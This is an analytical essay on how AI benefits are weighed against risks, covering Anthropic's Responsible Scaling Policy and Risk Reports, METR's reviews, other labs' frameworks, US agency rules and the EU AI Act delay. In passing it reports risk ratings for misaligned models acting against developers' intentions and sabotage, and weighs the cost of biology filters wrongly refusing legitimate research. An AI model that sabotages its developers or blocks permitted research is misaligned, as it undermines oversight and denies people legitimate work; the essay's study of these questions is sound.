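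Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes hostile remarks about a group, but subtler bias in how it describes the group is harder to detect. Researchers also tend to care about performance. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which performance was by far the most common concern. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, adds that 2% of those papers mentioned any negative potential. She also cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. That can include a single small grant from a decade ago, so the figure shows how common the ties are but little about their effect.

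If governments require strong proof before they restrict AI, and no proof before a company releases it, most of their mistakes will be failures to restrict harmful AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell respond by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what a system may do, and they accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone these. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. The researchers see a lack of evidence as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they checked fully required independent risk assessments.

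Their opponents can reply that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bommasani's group wanted strong evidence only for what it called highly committal policy and also favoured registration and incident reporting. Process rules impose burdens too, though Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell call the downside of registration practically negligible. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that under EU law a compulsory evaluation must reveal something useful about the risk. There must also be no less burdensome test that works equally well, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They give the example of three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A regulator could begin with the least burdensome, which directs the model to the faulty code, and require the harder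 tests only if the model does well.

This supports the complaint as much as it answers it. An EU regulator has to justify the burden of testing a model, but the AI Act does not require the developer to show that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

A stronger reply is that the 15 goals would do little to measure benefits. Nearly all of them concern risks, security or incidents. Only the monitoring reports, which cover a system's "uses and impacts", would be likely to produce much evidence of its benefits. A government that adopted the whole list would know far more about harms but would still get its benefit figures from the companies.

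### The argument that caution has uncounted costs

A death caused by a system that a regulator approved will probably lead to an inquiry, but the family of someone who would have been saved by a delayed system may never learn that it existed. Economists have long made this argument about new medicines. It also applies to AI governance, since an assessor who follows the ten sets of rules will look hard for harms but may never have to estimate what people lose if a system is not approved.

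Lagarde made a similar argument for Europe. Technology companies account for about two-thirds of the productivity gap that has opened between the EU and the United States since 2000, and she warned that the risks of underestimating AI and falling behind again were too great to ignore. Her lowest estimate was that AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to the euro area's total factor productivity growth for ten years. That growth had averaged only 0.5% a year in the previous decade.

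That estimate gives a rough cost of delay. If output rose in step with productivity, starting a year late would leave it 0.3% lower in each of the ten years, a total loss of 3% of one year's output, or about €450 billion for the euro area. New Jersey's committee argued that waiting also makes adoption harder, so the cost would grow with time.

The estimate of these losses is only as reliable as the forecast. In effect, Lagarde was asking Europe to act before the evidence was available, because the consequences of being wrong would be so severe. This applies the reasoning of the precautionary principle to a missed opportunity instead of a danger. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for benefits needs a good reason to reject it for harms.

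The state committees' reports are also evidence that policymakers consider what AI might offer, and that the omission is mainly in the formal assessments. The argument about caution is most convincing where somebody has measured the benefit. A city that keeps out Waymo can estimate how many more injury crashes it will have as a result, but a government that delays an AI assistant for its staff can't estimate what it has lost, because the evidence for the assistant is so poor. The company that sells the assistant could run a trial to settle the question.

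### The argument for unequal standards when harm is irreversible

Unequal standards of proof are normal where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Criminal courts require more proof than civil courts because wrongly imprisoning someone is worse than wrongly making them pay. For an AI system, let p be the probability that it causes a disaster costing L, and let G be what it is worth if it doesn't. Releasing it does more good than harm on average if

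(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G/(G + L)

If the disaster would be as bad as the benefit is good, the developer can release the system at any risk below 50%. If the disaster would be 99 times as bad, the risk has to be below 1%. A critic then needs to show only a small chance of disaster, while the developer needs strong evidence that the disaster won't happen.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time.

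Permanent harm gives a further reason for caution, because waiting keeps the choice open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but has a 5% chance of a flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm soon after release and wipe out the benefits.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release now, harm is permanent | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
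| Release now, harm can be repaired for 100 units | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait a year for a study that would find the flaw | 0.95 × 90 | 85.5 |

Waiting is much better if the harm is permanent, and slightly worse if someone can repair it. This supports strict rules for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, but not for a medical note-taking tool, whose mistakes doctors can usually correct.

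Waiting helps only if the study would find the flaw. If it would reveal nothing, a year's delay loses 9.5 units and leaves the danger unchanged. Delay can also do permanent harm, since people die of illnesses that a better diagnosis would have caught. And if L has no upper limit, the argument for waiting would block almost any technology, because people can always imagine a worse disaster. To be useful, the argument needs a specific account of how the disaster would happen and at least a rough estimate of p.

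*Regulating AI* goes further and suggests putting the whole burden of proof on the developer, as an alternative to managing risks after a technology has spread. Under this form of the precautionary principle, the first question is what evidence of benefit would justify spreading the technology at all. The formula gives this some support because the acceptable risk depends on G as well as L, so a strict standard of proof for harm isn't enough if the benefit estimate is loose. If the disaster is 99 times as bad as the true benefit is good, a developer who claims twice the true benefit raises the acceptable risk from 1% to almost 2%.

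### Certifying benefits

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes that independent bodies certify AI systems for the good they do as well as for safety. A certificate would cover a system in use, not a model in a laboratory. The lowest tier would require the documents and risk checks that many companies already have, and each higher tier would require stronger evidence that people are better off.

The idea borrows from three fields. Medicine ranks evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, has four levels of certification and lets a building earn credit in some areas without being perfect in all. SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data, is voluntary, but suppliers had little choice once corporate buyers began to insist on it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI buyers need something similar because they can't tell a good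 system from a worse one with the same marketing. They cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good.

They expect the objection that nobody has the evidence needed for certification, and answer that leading developers already produce safety evaluations, monitoring logs, incident records and compliance documents. That answer works for the lowest tier, but nearly all of this evidence concerns harm, so somebody would have to produce the evidence for the higher tiers from scratch. Trials like METR's are expensive and go out of date quickly, so a certificate of benefit would need to name the model version and include an expiry date.

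A certificate would also have to name the use it covers. Certification could work reasonably well for a tool with one job, such as a sepsis alarm or a maths tutor, provided the certifier tested it in several places. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did far better in some hospitals than in others. A general chatbot does thousands of jobs, and a single certificate for all of them would mean very little.

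Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, along with public oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach the same verdicts. They don't explain who would pay for this. If developers paid, each certificate would amount to a commissioned study, and certifiers would compete for customers who want to pass. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

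LEED building certification is a warning as well as a model. In 2009, researchers at Canada's National Research Council compared 100 LEED buildings with similar conventional ones. The LEED buildings used less energy on average, but 28% to 35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts, and buildings with higher certification levels did not reliably use less. The certificates mostly rewarded design features, and nobody had to prove the savings afterwards. An AI certificate that rewarded plans for measuring benefits would probably have the same problem.

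The most promising part of the proposal is the lesson from SOC 2 that large buyers can demand evidence without waiting for a law, though Connecticut has also begun a pilot of independent safety verification. When the British government tried out Microsoft's assistant, it could have chosen users by lottery from a longer list of volunteers and compared their work with that of the volunteers not chosen, at little extra cost. If large buyers did this routinely and published the results, certifiers would have evidence to assess.

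Buyers could also start with a simpler label that named the best evidence behind a product's claims, such as users' own estimates, the developer's own trial or an independent randomised trial, along with the date and the version tested. It would not judge the benefit itself. Checking such a label would take an afternoon, and a hospital choosing between two note-taking tools could see at once that one tool's claims rested on a trial and the other's on a survey.

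## How developers weigh benefits when releasing models

A hospital can ask the maker of a note-taking tool for a label like that. The developer of a new general-purpose model usually judges the benefits itself, before many outsiders have used the model. Anthropic has published more of this reasoning than its competitors, so its documents are the best place to see how a company does it.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

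Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy is partly a way to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one must include a risk-benefit determination. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough.

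Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, so benefits could not make up for a missing safeguard. It dropped the commitment on the grounds that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. The size of the benefits can now affect whether Anthropic goes ahead with a model.

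The policy is much more specific about risks than about benefits. For each model, Anthropic has to report the tests it ran, the results, the safeguards and how well they work, and analyse the risk that remains. It only has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. Anthropic must produce a separate benefits analysis if it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and defends going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk. If that defence plays a major role, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors.

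The Claude Code trial took about nine months from launch to paper, so if Anthropic waited until risks became high to start a benefit study, the results would miss the next Risk Report and perhaps the one after.

GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, describes Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic promises to report its progress. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires no similar list for benefits, though Anthropic could easily write one, for instance by promising a controlled comparison to measure how much time Claude saves the nonprofits that use it.

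### The benefits section of February 2026

The February Risk Report mostly covers four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then describes three kinds of benefit. It says it puts extra effort into useful applications such as life sciences, develops safety practices that other developers can afford to copy, and informs the public and policymakers about AI.

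Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, has a team that helps users who do social good, publishes safety methods, and supported SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models. It also built tools that let Claude search scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists used these tools in a 28-day period.

That last figure measures use, which is the closest the section comes to measuring a benefit. If the tools saved each scientist an hour a month compared with the next best option, the total would equal the work of about 62 full-time scientists. If they saved each scientist ten minutes, it would equal the work of about ten. If they sent enough people after false leads, the total would be negative. On a page about its work with nonprofits, schools and scientists, Anthropic acknowledges that the projects are new and many of their effects will take time to appear.

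The section also leaves out Anthropic's own estimate, published three months earlier, that AI could add 1.8% a year to labour productivity growth. The omission fits Anthropic's decision to count only the benefits it adds beyond the rest of the industry, since most users would switch to ChatGPT or Gemini if Claude vanished and keep most of the time they save. For the general claim that AI can have vast benefits, the report links to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a forecasting essay by chief executive Dario Amodei.

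Anthropic's determination rests more on the company's position than on what its models do for users. The company concludes that its work passes the test "by keeping our company in position" to carry out these activities. Two of the three kinds of benefit are ways of making AI less risky, so they must be weighed against any risk that Anthropic adds by competing. The company accepts that it may speed up other developers, who can train their models on Claude's output, copy its ideas or attract more investment because Claude sells well. It says faster progress might be dangerous, for example by leaving less time for safety research, or might help, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. A cost-benefit test that omits the effect on other developers could reach the wrong conclusion even if the rest of it is right.

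Anthropic argues that the benefits don't need to be large because the risks are low, though it says the benefits section "may become more load-bearing" if risks rise. This is reasonable as long as the expected harm is small, but a very unlikely event can still have a large expected cost. One source Anthropic cites estimates that Covid-19 caused $13.8 trillion in lost output. A one in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster that size has an expected cost of about $1.4 billion a year, which discounts for nonprofits would not offset.

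### The August 2026 report

The next Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test.

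*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through all 186 pages of the company's report. He summarises 11 claims from the benefits section, including Anthropic's support for state safety laws, its work on labour market disruption, its refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses, and its limited release of a model called Mythos Preview. Risks had risen since February, but the benefits in his summary were still activities, with no measured outcomes.

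Some of these claims could also lead Anthropic to count its safeguards twice. It assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, then lists "robust safeguards" among the benefits. Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm without safeguards and 20 with them, and does 10 units of good. The model fails the test, because 10 is less than 20. If Anthropic also counts the 80 units of prevented harm as a benefit, the model seems to pass by 90 to 20. Safeguards are a separate benefit only if other developers copy them, which is what Anthropic argued in February. That claim would need evidence that others did copy them and would not have developed them anyway.

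The risk side at least contains numbers that a reader can dispute. For novel biological weapons, thezvi reports, Anthropic estimated three probabilities:

| Step | Estimated chance |
| --- | --- |
| A given well-resourced group attempts to build one | 1% to 10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% to 20% |

Multiplying these figures gives each group between a one in 200,000 and a one in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten such groups would have a combined chance of between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest estimates thezvi quotes. For a disaster the size of Covid-19, the expected cost is between $70 million and $28 billion a year. If Claude raised the chance by a tenth, it would add between $7 million and $2.8 billion a year to that cost.

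The range is too wide to settle much, and thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. But anyone who disagrees can change an input and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a list of discounts and policy papers.

The risk figures also come from the company and have already needed correcting. According to thezvi, Anthropic now thinks the biological risk it rated "very low" in February was "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a mistake that lasted 11 months. The upgraded filters date from May 2025 and the August report covers events up to 15 July 2026, so the 11 months almost certainly included February, when Anthropic published its determination. The value of d in the opening section's formula was therefore below 1, and nobody outside the company could have known.

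### What outside reviewers examine

Anthropic has invited outsiders to review parts of its risk assessments. Section 3.6 of its policy lists what they should address: whether the report gives enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claim, and how to reduce the risks further. They also judge Anthropic's redactions to the public version. The list does not mention benefits. A reviewer could dispute the risk-benefit determination as a "key claim", but the policy does not call for a check of the figures behind it.

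Anthropic's policy makes it unlikely that a reviewer would be the right person to check the company's claims about benefits, because Anthropic wants reviewers with experience of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Someone with that background may not know whether a literature search tool saves biologists any time. Since July, Anthropic has been able to split a report between reviewers by subject, so it could send the benefits section to an economist without changing its rules.

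METR has done the published reviews so far, and all of them concern risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed an early trial of the idea. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and in May it reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research but not its two sections on weapons.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review. Anthropic did not veto or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Most of METR's criticisms appeared in full, which is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates them.

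A full outside review is required only if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi, who would have.

### Filters against biological misuse

Anthropic runs filters that scan conversations in real time and block help with known chemical and biological weapons. In February it had not extended them to everything that might help someone design a new weapon, because wider filters would also block legitimate life sciences research. The company wrote that it was unclear whether it could reduce the risk to very low levels and still pass a cost-benefit test "from a societal point of view".

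Here a benefit estimate directly affects how much protection the public gets, and Anthropic had not published one. A rough one is not hard to make. Suppose, with invented figures, that scientists send Claude a million legitimate biology questions a week, and wider filters would wrongly block 0.5% of them. If each refusal takes ten minutes of a scientist's time, that adds up to about 43,000 hours a year, or $2.6 million at $60 an hour. The filters would have to cut the yearly chance of a Covid-sized disaster by only about one in five million to be worth it.

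On these numbers, the filters seem well worth the delays they cause, but they could easily do much more harm to research. A refusal might stop a project instead of delaying it by ten minutes, and most of the value of medical research comes from a few projects that succeed. The filters might also achieve less than expected if a determined group could use another company's model. Anthropic could investigate both possibilities. It already exempts some users from the filters after vetting them. If more laboratories applied than it could vet at once, it could vet them in random order and compare the progress of those admitted early with that of those still waiting, much like the staggered rollout in the call-centre study.

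Since February Anthropic has changed its rules in two ways. In May it revised the threshold for concern about novel weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts. The new one covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle. Anthropic's reason was to follow the threat more closely, but a model could help a weapons team a great deal without replacing such a specialist, so models will probably reach the new threshold later. Anthropic also now promises to extend its strong protections to a wider set of uses once a model crosses the threshold. thezvi reports that Anthropic has already put "draconian" filters on biology in a more recent model, Mythos 5. Anthropic seems to have leaned towards caution there, but how much the filters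 hinder researchers is still unknown.

### Staff productivity as a benefit and a risk

A company can advertise that its AI makes programmers faster, but a speedup among its own researchers may also be a warning, because AI that speeds up AI research could make models more dangerous before anyone has learned to control them. In December 2025, Anthropic reported in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* that its staff thought Claude had made them about 50% more productive. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company used a similar question to help judge whether Claude was close to automating AI research.

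When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, most of its automated tests were no longer informative because Claude scored near the top. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cutoff for ruling out that it could match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company reported that none of them thought the model, with better supporting tools, had a more than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The same people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

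METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and they explained that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model. It did not do the same with the other 11, so any mistakes in the other direction would have stayed in the results.
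- One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped it from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.
- The survey's title and opening lines told staff that it would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, which may have encouraged answers that kept it below.
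- METR doubted that people can judge such things accurately, since the programmers in its own first trial had been wrong about the direction of AI's effect on their speed.

METR also objected to the reasoning, arguing that progress could become dangerously fast without full automation if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the research direction. METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the rating because of its own tests, and because the model had been public for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field.

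A median productivity gain of 100% is different from Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as the policy points out. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. If AI doesn't speed up the supply of computers, they still contribute only a factor of three, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Researchers who are twice as productive would probably fall well short of that, especially if they spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

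By August the company had better evidence. According to thezvi, it had built a test called CoBench from problems its staff had solved, and measured how often a model could find the cause. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would mean a model could replace its research staff. Benzinga's report on the same document, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic deployed, and that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so any benefit or risk from it comes mostly through the company's own work.

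When an AI agent's success rate rises, the time it saves researchers can grow even faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes three hours by hand, checking an agent's version takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, the expected time is 2.75 hours, a saving of about 8%. If it succeeds half the time, the expected time is two hours, a saving of about 33%, or four times as much.

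OpenAI also treats faster AI research as a danger in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. A model reaches the "high" level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "critical" if it can improve itself without people, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

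The same gains from AI coding tools can count as both a benefit and a risk, which could help outsiders get accurate figures. A company has a reason to report large gains when it is selling the tools and small ones when it wants to stay below a safety threshold. If it had to use the same figure, from the same staff and month, in its marketing and its risk report, overstating the gains would bring it closer to the threshold and understating them would weaken its marketing.

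### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers have rules for when a model needs safeguards, and these rules mostly don't consider benefits. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company can release a model with "high" capability only once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can't relax those safeguards because a model has large benefits. It may relax them if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

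Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, similarly requires the company to make a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it widely releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. Under the three risk levels in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta stops developing a model with "critical" risk, keeps one with "high" risk from general release until it has reduced the risk, and may release one with "moderate" risk. Meta describes the potential benefits to society as the reason for building advanced AI, but sets no test for those benefits.

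If a release rule ignores benefits, a company can't use an inflated benefit estimate to justify releasing a dangerous model. But below the risk threshold, a model that does some harm and no good passes as easily as a useful one. Above it, the company has no stated way to decide whether a safeguard blocks too much legitimate work, so it has to make that judgement privately. Anthropic, by contrast, raises the question of benefits explicitly but has little evidence to answer it.

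Google's AI Principles have included a benefit test since 2018. Google promised to proceed where it believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and applied a similar test to technologies with a material risk of harm. In February 2025 it rewrote the principles and dropped its list of uses it would not pursue, which included weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but kept the benefit test in slightly different words.

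The principles require benefits to "substantially" exceed risks. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's rule, because the margin allows for some overestimation of benefits. But the principles don't include a figure for "substantially" or identify who makes the estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether a product met the test.

### The cost of delaying a model

A developer can also reduce risk by waiting. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In one, the company has a clear lead with such a model but no strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. According to thezvi, the August report listed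 an extended delay to Mythos Preview among the company's benefits. But a delay also deprives people of whatever the new model would have done for them, and the policy includes no method for estimating that loss.

A company that waited two weeks before using each new model for research into making AI more capable would give up some staff productivity because that productivity may be dangerous. The loss would probably be small. If the company produced four models a year, and each made researchers 10% more productive than the last, each researcher would lose the equivalent of about four working days a year.

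The benefits lost by delaying a new model's training are much harder to estimate. Anthropic's growth forecast assumed that AI would stay at its late-2025 level, so it doesn't estimate the value of a better model. A six-week delay would deprive users only of any improvements the next model would offer over the current one, and only for six weeks.

Amodei's 2024 essay forecast that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, making research ten times as fast. At that rate, medicine would lose roughly nine days of ordinary progress for each day this period started late. The loss would be about a year if useful capabilities arrived the full six weeks late, and 27 days if they arrived only three days late. The true loss would probably be nearer the smaller figure as long as competitors kept working, because people could use their models instead. For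 the same reason, a delay by one company adds little safety unless other developers slow down too.

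## Benefit estimates in government and court decisions

No law requires AI developers to estimate a model's benefits before releasing it. US federal agencies have had a similar duty since 2024, but only for some of the AI they use themselves.

### US federal agencies

The current rules for federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo known as M-25-21 that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. An agency must write an impact assessment before it uses "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment must give the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and cover costs, data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights.

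An agency can support its estimate with either "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". For example, an agency that wants software to rank disability claims by urgency could run it on old files and report that urgent cases would have been answered nine days sooner. It could also satisfy the rule by writing only that the software will let staff concentrate on difficult cases.

The agency makes the estimate, sometimes with the vendor's help. If it has no access to the model or its data, it can send test data to the vendor and use the results. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps, and the official who signs to accept the risk sees the reviewer's comments. Most companies' benefit figures get less checking than this, but FDA staff, who don't work for the device's maker, examine a high-risk medical device much more closely.

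Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and that judgment is a claim about benefits. The officer's job includes promoting the agency's AI goals.

Agencies must publish an AI strategy, a compliance plan, a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and a summary of each waiver with the reasons for it. They do not have to publish the impact assessments. Outsiders can learn that an agency uses a tool and roughly what it is for, but not how the agency calculated the benefit, what the reviewer thought, or whether the tool delivered it. So they can't tell whether a weak estimate has ever stopped a project.

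Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes how much of the 2024 Biden memo the Trump administration kept. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The 2024 memo barred agencies from using AI systems whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh their risks. The 2025 memo omits that sentence. It requires agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate, but no longer requires them to compare the risks with the benefits they have written down.

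### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and places extra duties on the companies involved. Article 7 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add uses to the list. In deciding whether to add a use, the Commission must consider eleven things, including the size and likelihood of the benefit to individuals, groups or society.

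Fourie (2025) argues in *Deciding How to Respond* that the EU AI Act has no mechanism for assessing societal benefits alongside risks. Article 7 is a narrow exception. It requires the Commission to consider benefits when it changes the list of high-risk systems, but it does not apply when a company puts a system on sale. It also does not specify who should estimate the benefits or how much weight the estimate should get. The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet, so the benefit criterion has had little chance to affect anyone.

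Those duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of changes to the AI Act that it expected to save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The estimate appears in the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the calculations are in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

| Change | Calculation | Saving a year |
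| --- | --- | --- |
| No longer oblige companies to train staff in AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Postpone the high-risk duties until standards are ready | 34% × (€100 million to €500 million, plus €100 million) | €68 million to €204 million |
| Move some supervision from national authorities to the EU | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify paperwork for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
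| Stop registering systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

The largest saving is in staff training and is unrelated to the delay. Officials had surveyed members of the AI Pact, a group of companies that promised to follow parts of the Act early, about their training costs. They judged the answers too high for an average company and assumed €1,000 instead.

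The estimated saving from the delay depends on the same survey, which got 44 responses. Companies that build high-risk systems expect to pay more if they have to comply before technical standards exist. Of the respondents, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. Those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

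Taking the middle of each range, counting "over 80%" as 80%, and assuming that the 40% who gave no figure expected no increase gives exactly the Commission's average of 34%. Leaving out that 40% would give an average of about 57% and a saving of €113 million to €340 million. The Commission also ignored the ordinary compliance costs that companies can put off when the duties start later. For both reasons, its estimate is probably too low.

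The Commission put no figure on the harm from delaying the high-risk rules. It accepted that a later start could delay the protection of fundamental rights, and concluded that this "appears proportionate". The estimated saving from the delay is 15 to 45 cents a year for each of the EU's 450 million people. If the rules would prevent more harm than that, for instance by reducing wrongful rejections for jobs and loans, the harm from postponing them would outweigh the saving. It would take little harm per person to exceed that amount, although the rules might not have prevented much harm in their first year without standards in place.

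The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, points out that officials could at least have compared the changes with the status quo, and that the Commission's own guidance warns against counting savings without also counting the regulatory benefits lost. It also notes that companies that had already prepared for August 2026 may now face extra costs.

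The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from a whole package of digital laws. Bonini (2025), in a news report the same day, attributed the €5 billion to the AI Act changes, though the AI Act delay accounts for at most about 15% of the package's yearly savings.

The estimate probably did not cause the delay. More than 40 European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, two months before the survey began. Niestadt (2026) describes late standards and late appointments of national authorities as the background to the proposal in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The amendment came into force six days before the duties would have started. The duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus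 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### British forecasts of public-sector savings

In July 2024, days after a general election, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, published a forecast for the new government. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of staff time. Excluding jobs with severe staff shortages, such as nursing, lowered the saving to a sixth. The institute valued this smaller saving at £41 billion a year from a £240 billion wage bill, or £37 billion after running costs.

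Researchers at the Tony Blair Institute started from descriptions of nearly 1,000 American occupations in O*NET, a US government database, according to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial*. They used GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, to assess which tasks AI could do. The news site 404 Media covered the study under the headline *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. In a statement reproduced in *The Tony Blair Institute did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results* (2024), the institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results" and had built on earlier academic papers.

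The reply is partly reasonable. Economists often use language models to sort thousands of tasks, and human raters would also have been guessing. But judging that AI could help with a task doesn't measure how much time it saves. The forecast saving, a fifth of a 7.4-hour day, is nearly 90 minutes, more than three times the 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported saving with Microsoft's Copilot. Some of the difference arises because the forecast also covered robots and other software. The institute acknowledged that turning the saved time into money would mean cutting about a million jobs.

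Blair's account suggests that an AI company contributed to some of the thinking. In an interview reported in ITPro's *Tony Blair thinks AI is a silver bullet for public sector efficiency*, he described a study of the welfare department "with one of Britain's leading AI companies" and said AI could automate 40% of the tasks there.

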